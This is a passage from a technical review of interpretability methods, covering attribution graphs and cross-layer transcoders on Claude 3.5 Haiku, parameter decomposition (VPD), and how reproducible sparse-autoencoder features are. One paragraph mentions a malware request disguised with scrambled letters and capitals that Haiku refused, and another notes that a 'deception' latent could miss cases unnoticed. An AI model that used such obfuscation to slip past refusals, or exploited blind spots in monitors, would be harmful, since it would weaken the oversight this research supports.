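In the simplified graph, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities. Both routes lead to a group that promotes "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the graph suggests that Haiku uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

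Interventions on Haiku supported the two-step route. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the group that promotes capital cities, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the team activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland in place of the Texas latents, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest result, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer.

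Some of the other confirmations are weaker than they look. The researchers kept attention fixed during interventions, so changing one latent will almost certainly have the predicted effect on the latents it connects to directly. Indirect effects and changes in the model's answer are more informative. The researchers also often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values, and they usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. These tests show that an influence has the predicted direction, but provide little evidence about whether it has the predicted size.

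### How much of Haiku the graphs explain

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The largest had these properties:

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

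Without error terms, the research model's replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score. This figure does not apply to Haiku, where agreement could well be lower because the CLT has almost twice the reconstruction error.

The local replacement model does not have this problem, but it can still respond differently from the original model to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making identical small changes in both versions of the research model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably with each further layer. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly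 worse on this test, so a larger CLT is not necessarily more faithful.

A test with more favourable results compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with how much ablating the first latent changed the second in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. That is high enough to make the graphs useful for choosing experiments, though the team ablated each latent over only a few layers.

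Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a rough personal judgement, and their published cases come from the successful quarter. They say that even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits in an attribution graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph normally explains one output token, while modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might help researchers make sense of longer texts.

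People also make mistakes when they label latents. The team had a rare chance to check their labels on arithmetic, where they could plot each latent's value on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text examples. They had labeled one latent as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't list every input for a concept such as refusal, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

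### What error terms and frozen attention leave out

An error term can influence later latents, but nothing in the graph leads into it, so any path traced backward to one stops there. In one example, a user asked Haiku to write malware and disguised the request with scrambled letters and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that matter.

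Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one token over another. It shows only what information moved between tokens. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Researchers had already explained this mechanism, the induction head, in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could count as a step backwards in this respect.

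The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The standard graph traces Haiku's answer, "B", to the letter beside 1945, but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the part of the computation a reader most wants to know about. Further manual work found three latents that were active on correct answers and had an important effect on the response.

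Graphs also omit inactive latents, although their inactivity can be part of the explanation. Haiku has latents, active by default, that promote saying it can't answer. When a question is about a famous person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other latents suppress these default ones. A graph for the Jordan question alone would not show the suppressed latents. The team found them by comparing the Jordan question with one about an invented name, Michael Batkin.

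Later work began to fill the attention gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which Anthropic researchers published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, explains attention patterns through interactions between latents and adds this information to attribution graphs. This is difficult because an attention score depends on a query at one position and a key at another, so a researcher has to consider pairs of latents. With 235 active latents at each position, there could be about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens.

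Sparse attention makes this search smaller. Draye and colleagues combined CLTs with the version of GPT-2 small that they had retrained to use few attention links. To account for 90% of the influence along a connection in the graph, they needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. These savings apply only to the retrained model.

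### Testing circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Most attribution graphs describe mechanisms that nobody had mapped before, which makes errors hard to detect. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (Merullo et al., 2025) therefore tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already partly explained. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year so that it is later than 1711. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier found MLP neurons that promote two-digit numbers above the starting year's last two digits and suppress those below.

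The Goodfire team trained a CLT with 589,824 latents on 100 million tokens. About 79 latents were active per token, and the replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. The team made a graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the latents with the greatest influence on the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year to see which answers each latent promoted.

Several latents clearly had to do with comparing numbers. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" was active in ordinary text just before the larger years in lists of dates. But in the test sentences, it mainly promoted numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would wrongly promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Another latent contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted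 small numbers, which worked against the correct answer.

The team also found a latent that promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it activates before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons". It may represent a general idea of opposites. The earlier account had no clear counterpart to it.

Goodfire concluded that the CLT had found relevant and interpretable parts of the mechanism without the original study's laborious experiments, although its picture was less clean. The team selected latents from a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the irrelevant ones. Their main measure also considered each latent's direct effect in isolation, which may explain why some latents behaved differently in ordinary text. They did not report ablating these latents in GPT-2, so the study doesn't establish whether the extra latents are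 part of GPT-2's mechanism or artefacts of the CLT.

### The cost of writing to every later layer

Ordinary transcoders need one decoder matrix per layer. In a CLT with L layers, the first layer's latents need L decoder matrices, the second layer's need L − 1, and so on, which makes

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

in total. With a fixed number of latents per layer, the number of parameters therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. So does the computation, if the program multiplies by every decoder matrix in full.

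In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using 65,536 latents in each of the model's 16 layers. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million entries. The CLT has 16 encoder matrices and 136 decoder matrices, or about 20 billion parameters in total. Separate transcoders with as many latents would have about 4 billion. A CLT for a model with twice as many layers would need 528 decoder matrices, almost four times as many.

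Sparsity can remove most of the wasted computation. Nearly all latents are zero on any given token, so a specialised program called a sparse kernel can look up only the decoder columns of the active ones. Looking up scattered columns is slower per number than multiplying whole matrices, so for a dictionary as wide as the Llama one, the sparse method was faster only with fewer than about 100 active latents. Training reached that point about a third of the way through, and the software then switched to the sparse method automatically.

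Sparse kernels do not reduce the memory needed to store the parameters. At two bytes each, the 20 billion parameters need about 41 gigabytes, and training needs more for gradients and running averages. *Sharding* spreads this memory across GPUs by dividing the latents among them. Each GPU computes its latents' contribution to every reconstruction, and the GPUs then add their results. Ameisen and colleagues used the same approach, but found that a CLT multiplies the network bandwidth needed per GPU by the number of layers in the model.

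With these techniques, training the Llama CLT took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Storing activations at lower precision and compressing them cut disk use from about 20 terabytes to 4, but the lower precision introduced an error of 12.5%. The run used only 300 million tokens, about a fiftieth of the number used for Haiku.

Open CLTs are small, and memory, network traffic and a lack of public software seem to be larger obstacles than computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 1.6% of the compute used to train the model itself. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* describes its software as the first open-source implementation to train CLTs at the billion-parameter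 scale, and lists releasing CLTs for larger models as future work.

Transcoders that write to only one layer are easier to scale. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and describes training transcoders for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. But the paper also questions how much transcoders add, and its subtitle calls many of their features "neurons in disguise". It compared transcoders with sparsified versions of the original neurons by running each as a full replacement model, and the transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both CLTs and single-layer transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. They sparsified the neurons only by setting weakly active ones to zero, and they used different measures, so the two findings don't directly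 contradict each other. Together, the findings suggest that low reconstruction error at each layer is a poor guide to how well the full replacement model works.

### Why single-prompt graphs don't add up to a general account

Every attribution graph depends on the attention weights, normalisation divisors and error terms of one prompt. Combining many graphs is difficult because the same mechanism can use different latents on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Latents also became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger CLT leaves less unexplained on each prompt but makes it harder to recognise the same mechanism across prompts.

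An alternative is to study the connections between latents directly, since many of these don't depend on the prompt. The *virtual weight* from one latent to a later one is the dot product of two vectors. The first is the sum of everything the earlier latent writes, per unit of activation, before the later one reads. The second is the direction the later latent responds to. A complete table of virtual weights would describe all such direct connections in the replacement model.

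Superposition makes this table misleading. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so the latents' directions overlap and almost every pair has a virtual weight. Haiku's 30 million latents form up to 450 trillion pairs. Two latents that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them that never affects the model's behaviour. Weights that arise from this overlap and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called *interference weights*.

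In the research model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to apparently unrelated latents. The list made more sense when they favoured pairs that were often active together, but this correction misses inhibition, because a latent that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time. Restricting the analysis to latents active on addition problems worked better, and most of those connections made sense.

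*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) tested individual weights by their effect on a trained transformer's predictions. It used a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, and replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents plus an error term. Writing out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and outputs increased the number of weights to about 331 million.

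In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction worse, though other paths usually outweigh it. A researcher who looked only at the largest weights would mistake this accidental weight for something the model had learned.

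The team measured each weight's *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its *helpfulness*, how much removing it would increase the loss. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. A weight's size was a much less reliable guide to either property.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, severely damaged performance. In a random sample, almost half the weights were helpful on average. The team estimated that the most helpful 2.4%, still about 8 million weights, might provide 90% of the total benefit. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight also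 took too much compute, even in this tiny model.

Researchers originally studied one prompt at a time because of interference, but this experiment shows that filtering it out would not be enough to make the whole model readable. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would help much, because so many of the remaining weights are useful. They suspect that the model would look sparser if it were described with different units, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech.

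## Splitting a model's weights into components

A transcoder usually has many more units than the MLP layer it replaces has neurons, and often a different nonlinear function, so it can perform computations that the original layer could not. If it does, an attribution graph describes the transcoder's computation rather than the network's. Bushnaq and colleagues also object that such dictionaries don't show which weights to change to edit a behaviour, and that they make it hard to predict how the network will act on text unlike the text used to study it.

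Parameter decomposition avoids this mismatch because whichever components a researcher keeps still form a set of weights for the original architecture, with the same neurons and attention heads. The method also works on any weight matrix, including those in attention layers, which standard attribution graphs treat as fixed.

### Four demands on the components

Researchers look for components that meet four demands:

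1. Together, they add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each one is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

The third demand is the strictest. Suppose that on some prompt, component A raises the logit of the right answer by 3 and component B lowers it by 3. Removing both together would miss these effects. But if a researcher keeps a share a of the first component and a share b of the second, the logit changes by

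3(a − b),

which is zero only when the two shares are equal. Under the third demand, both components count as needed.

A worthless decomposition could also pass the joint removal test. For each training text, someone could invent a set of weights that reproduces the network's output on that text, and mark it as needed only there. This amounts to a lookup table, which can be built without looking inside the network. It fails the third demand, because switching on the components for other texts ruins the output. Components that meet this demand can be combined, so an explanation of one prompt should still hold when a researcher adds the components that explain another. Attribution graphs from transcoders lack this property.

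### How adversarial decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input extends along v and adds that multiple of u to the output, so v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes. The method can use more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. Strictly, these pieces are "subcomponents", because several in different matrices may form one mechanism. The team developed a way to group them but rarely used it, since most pieces made sense individually.

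A separate network, the importance function, estimates how much the model needs each component at each token position. The estimate, g, runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). The network computes g from the inputs to every weight matrix across the whole text. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model they decomposed.

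During training, the procedure multiplies each component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1.

A component can take any strength from its g value to 1, so one with g = 0.6 can take any strength from 0.6 to 1, and one with g = 1 always stays in full. The remainder always has g = 0, so it can take any strength from 0 to 1. The procedure then runs the masked model and measures the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's.

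Some values of r are random, and an adversary chooses the others, adjusting them step by step to make the divergence as large as possible. In the example above, if both components had wrongly received g = 0, random masks would shift the logit by 1 on average, while the adversary would keep all of A, remove all of B and shift it by 3. The gap widens as the number of components grows. With 100 such pairs, random masks would typically shift the logit by about 12 and the adversary by 300. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks only, an adversary could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

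The full training loss has five terms:

0.5 × adversarial error + 0.5 × random error + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10⁷ × remainder.

The importance term sums gᵖ over all components. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term comes closer to counting the components in use. The remainder term, the average squared entry of Δ, keeps the remainder small.

The frequency term discourages components that do two unrelated jobs, which the team had noticed in some decompositions. Splitting such a component in two doesn't reduce the importance term, because one half or the other is needed just as often as the whole was. The frequency term penalizes each use of a component slightly more if the component is used often. In a batch of 32,768 positions, the penalty is about 7.0 for a component needed at half of them, and 6.5 in total for two components each needed at a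 quarter.

### Results on a four-layer model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of The Pile, then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embedding table, into 38,912 components. Only about 10,000 components stayed alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position.

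| Components kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| All with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 27% comes from random masks, which leave about half of every unneeded component in the model, so it measures robustness and does not correspond to a short description. Using only the 205 needed components gives 12%. The results still compare well with the 10% for GPT-4's sparse autoencoder, which replaced activations at a single layer, but the comparison is loose because the models differ enormously in size. The team could have raised the lower figures by training on them directly, but argues that this would not have captured more of the original computation.

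Many components had a recognisable role. In the second attention layer, one responded to the word "it" and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most query and key components were spread across several heads, so a head is often the wrong unit of analysis. One query component and one key component, both needed at nearly every position, together made several heads attend to recent tokens. This query component was the only one in the layer whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

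### How much robustness is enough

The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one. The table shows how far the masked model's predictions diverge from the original model's as the adversary takes more steps.

| Adversarial steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would diverge from the original by about 8. At 160 steps the masked model diverges far more, even though the adversary can't mask any component that the importance function scores as indispensable.

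Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right aim. In a network with superposition, many circuits that are irrelevant to a prompt still add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, leaving the positive noise to add up. If each component in the earlier example's 100 pairs shifted the logit by only 0.03, random masks would change it by about 0.12, which hardly matters, but the adversary could still change it by 3. Counting all 200 components as needed would make the explanation much longer but barely more useful.

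In evaluation, they therefore make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic flaws rather than exploit the noise in one text. The table already includes this restriction, so such noise is unlikely to explain the whole collapse. The team suspects that much greater robustness is possible and calls its adversary relatively primitive.

They suggest, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the component removals people are likely to make. If someone deletes components used for biology, for example, the model should behave as before on other subjects. Researchers don't yet know how robust a decomposition must be before they can combine explanations of single prompts into a general account.

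### Six components or 150

Adversarial masks also test circuits. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with 58.6% probability. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in three ways for the components behind this prediction.

Six components were enough to predict "her" when all the others were removed together, and its probability rose to 89.5%. The six form two paths. One carries the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the other detects the verb and promotes an object pronoun. But when an adversary chose which of the removed components to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. Pruning with random masks gave a circuit of 14 components, which failed just as badly under the same kind of attack. Pruning against an adversary left 150 components, and the probability under attack was then 44.3%.

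The six components can produce the right word, but they don't suppress paths that lead to other words. A researcher who tested only joint removal would have mistaken them for the whole mechanism. In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues say this casts some doubt on other work that finds subnetworks by masking. Drori's unfaithful circuits in weight-sparse models, which were also found by pruning, support that concern.

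The small circuits are still useful for forming hypotheses. The team found another six-component circuit for "The prince lost his crown" and ran it on the princess sentence, where it predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

The more faithful circuit is also much harder to read. It takes 150 components to account for one word in a four-layer model, and the team didn't try to understand them all. Their graphs also show only how strongly one component influences another on a given prompt, not the function that connects them, which could be complicated for components on either side of an MLP's neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe their explanations as incomplete.

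### Comparison with transcoders

To compare methods, the team replaced all four MLP layers at once. With the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, under three ways of counting the parts. But VPD had an advantage on this test because it was trained to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output.

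VPD's clear lead disappeared when the team trained transcoders on the final predictions too. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23 in their best setting, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders had been trained on the original model's activations. When they instead received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, as in a full replacement model, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations failed when given the original ones, which suggests that they had learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the layers. Transcoders trained one layer at a time gave steadier results, raising the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test.

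VPD also seems to avoid splitting one concept into ever finer ones. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the 10,000 above). Transcoders used more latents whenever more were available. VPD's components were about as readable as ordinary transcoder latents. A language model that had to pick the odd one out among examples did about equally well with both, provided the team ignored importances below 0.1.

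### Editing the model by hand

If components correspond to real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Colons have many other uses, so they couldn't make the model predict "o" after every colon. They found six components in the third layer's MLP that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. In one of these, they replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes "o".

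The edit worked, but fine-tuning did better given enough data. The team compared the edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects at the same success rate, both near emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, LoRA still did better near emoticons, but the manual edit did less damage elsewhere. The team also admits it chose a task that suited its method. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, offers some further support. It reports better results from fine-tuning only the component whose label mentioned German exclusively.

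### From toy models to larger ones

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, worked on toy models, but each of its components was as large as the whole network. Storing 38,912 components of that size for the four-layer model would take about 1.1 trillion numbers, compared with about 121 million for rank-one components.

Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the rank-one components, the learned importance function and the random masks. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the method to Jenga, in which players remove blocks while keeping the tower standing. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to transformers. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, researchers had used such methods to find induction heads in a toy model and had applied them to one layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody had decomposed a full language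 model or tested the results against an adversary.

The training details for VPD don't list GPU-hours, but the schedule allows a rough estimate of the compute. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the language model. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the importance function alone took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, twice as many as training the language model. The masked runs added more. Gemma Scope, by contrast, took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. VPD also needs tuning for each new model, and Bushnaq and colleagues name six settings that usually have to change.

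They nevertheless described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" in their announcement, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) read out in full. Two other groups have since had trouble with the approach.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. It used a similar odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 20%. VPD's components scored 37% on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen. Yan and colleagues tried VPD on one matrix of GPT-2 small. The loss fell only after long training, then levelled off too high for a fair comparison of circuits.

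Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's low scores to its training signal. VPD evaluates a component by its effect on the final output, which in a deep network is many layers away. Their alternative trains components to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, while also learning an SAE-style dictionary of the residual stream in which each latent switches one component on or off. This method scored 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen. Adding the same local signal to VPD raised its scores only to 25% and 24%, so distance from the output can't fully explain VPD's low scores.

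Both groups were promoting rival methods, and neither had the original team's experience in tuning VPD. They also tested VPD on single matrices, whereas the original work decomposed all the matrices together. Still, these are the only tests of VPD on models this size discussed so far, and they don't support the claim that it is ready to scale.

Cao and colleagues also give up part of the original aim in their alternative. They omit the losses that make components add up to the weights and stay removable in any combination, because those losses had mixed or harmful effects in their experiments. Their components may therefore be readable but not faithful in the sense Bushnaq and colleagues require.

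Researchers fully decomposed a larger model, GPT-2 small, by splitting all 72 of its matrices into 442,368 components. In the "Mary and John" circuit, one attention head helps steer attention away from the repeated name. Deleting one query component and one key component from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern behind this behavior. Some components were coarser than the known mechanism. For example, one covered any token after a name, while the task needs the token after "John". For Gemma and Qwen, the researchers have still decomposed only one matrix per model.

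## Whether the results repeat under new seeds, data and controls

Most of the findings so far come from a single trained dictionary or a single search for a circuit. If such a finding describes the network, it should hold when researchers change their method but not the network, for example by training the dictionary with a new random seed or choosing another reasonable way to ablate the parts of the model outside the circuit. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for SAEs, and how well the findings hold up depends heavily on what they change.

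### New random seeds

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their latents first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the latents' encoder directions and once for their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

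Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each were trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed differed, but they shared just 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

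Many of these orphans were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted the latent's activity. A single training run therefore misses readable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. They also learned that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain much of the close match an earlier report found between dictionaries at neighbouring layers.

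Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They averaged the similarity over all matched pairs and got 0.80 for TopK SAEs on the same Pythia model. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model compared the two descriptions in a sample of these pairs and rated their closeness in meaning at 8.3 out of 10, while the least similar pairs scored 1.7. However, the dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and the team had picked the training settings that made each type of SAE most consistent. So the 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve, but is weaker evidence of how consistent a typical published SAE is. The most active latents also had a similarity of 0.96 between runs, compared with only 0.51 for the rarest. This is a drawback for safety work, where researchers may be looking for something that seldom happens.

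Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them measure stability latent by latent. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

reappearance rate = (other runs containing a similar direction) / 95,

with the same similarity threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. In the main experiment 52% were stable and 10% unstable, and the average rate was about 75%. This last figure is the closest equivalent to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but it is an easier test because it ignores the encoder.

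Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Latents that don't reappear across runs still contain some signal. If many features lie in a single plane, two SAEs can both find the plane but choose different directions within it, so none of those latents match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of them confined to one plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Similarly, in GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run covered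 nearly the same space as those from another. The team does not claim that this explains every unstable latent. Where it does, a finding about the region of activation space may repeat even though a finding about a single latent will not.

The type of SAE also makes a large difference, as these results for GPT-2 show.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
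|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

ReLU dictionaries, the oldest design, are the most repeatable here but the worst at reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found them more stable than TopK dictionaries. Song and colleagues, who tuned each design for consistency, found TopK more stable, so the ranking probably depends on how much each design is tuned.

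Training many SAEs to find out which latents to trust takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run on Pythia 70M. They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a stable latent above an unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. How often a latent is active scored only 0.61. The best single predictor, how closely a latent's direction resembles those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, scored 0.82. Six simple statistics together scored 0.87.

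Latents in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones. The team had expected the opposite, because every run would be forced to find the isolated directions. The matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches were almost uncorrelated. This is evidence against the possibility that crowded regions just offer more chances of an accidental match. A predictor fitted to Pythia 70M also worked on GPT-2 small, scoring 0.77, but only after the team rescaled the statistics to suit GPT-2. Without rescaling, it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

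### Dictionary size and sparsity

Changing the size of a dictionary changes its latents in more orderly ways. One is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides a latent into narrower ones, as with the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from Gemma Scope, where one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". A researcher who wants to detect all tokens that start with the letter can easily combine the two latents, so this kind of splitting does little harm.

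*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that activates on tokens starting with "s", but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" activates instead and also carries the first-letter information.

The training objective rewards this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short", and suppose both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The activation on "short" is then s + w. A dictionary can represent it in two ways:

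- With separate latents for s and w, two latents are active, each with strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
- With a single latent that points along s + w, one latent is active. The vector s + w has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the single latent. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the direction s twice. This happens whenever one feature never occurs without a more general one.

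Chanin and colleagues tested whether the absorbed "starts with S" component affects Gemma 2 2B's output. The "short" latent's direction contains about a fifth as much of this component as the main latent's does, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect once the team had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

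"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakly active. Researchers can check every token for spelling features, but they have no comparable check for deception, so a latent labelled "deception" could respond correctly to hundreds of examples and still miss some kinds of deception without anyone noticing.

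The choice of sparsity can also corrupt an SAE's dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, although researchers usually treat it as a free choice that trades simplicity against accuracy. They made artificial data from five features, with two active on average and one correlated with the others. An SAE with a matching L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When they started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. Four of its latents each took on some of the correlated feature, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative. On this account, a latent for French poetry in a language model might contain a little of "not Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely occur together.

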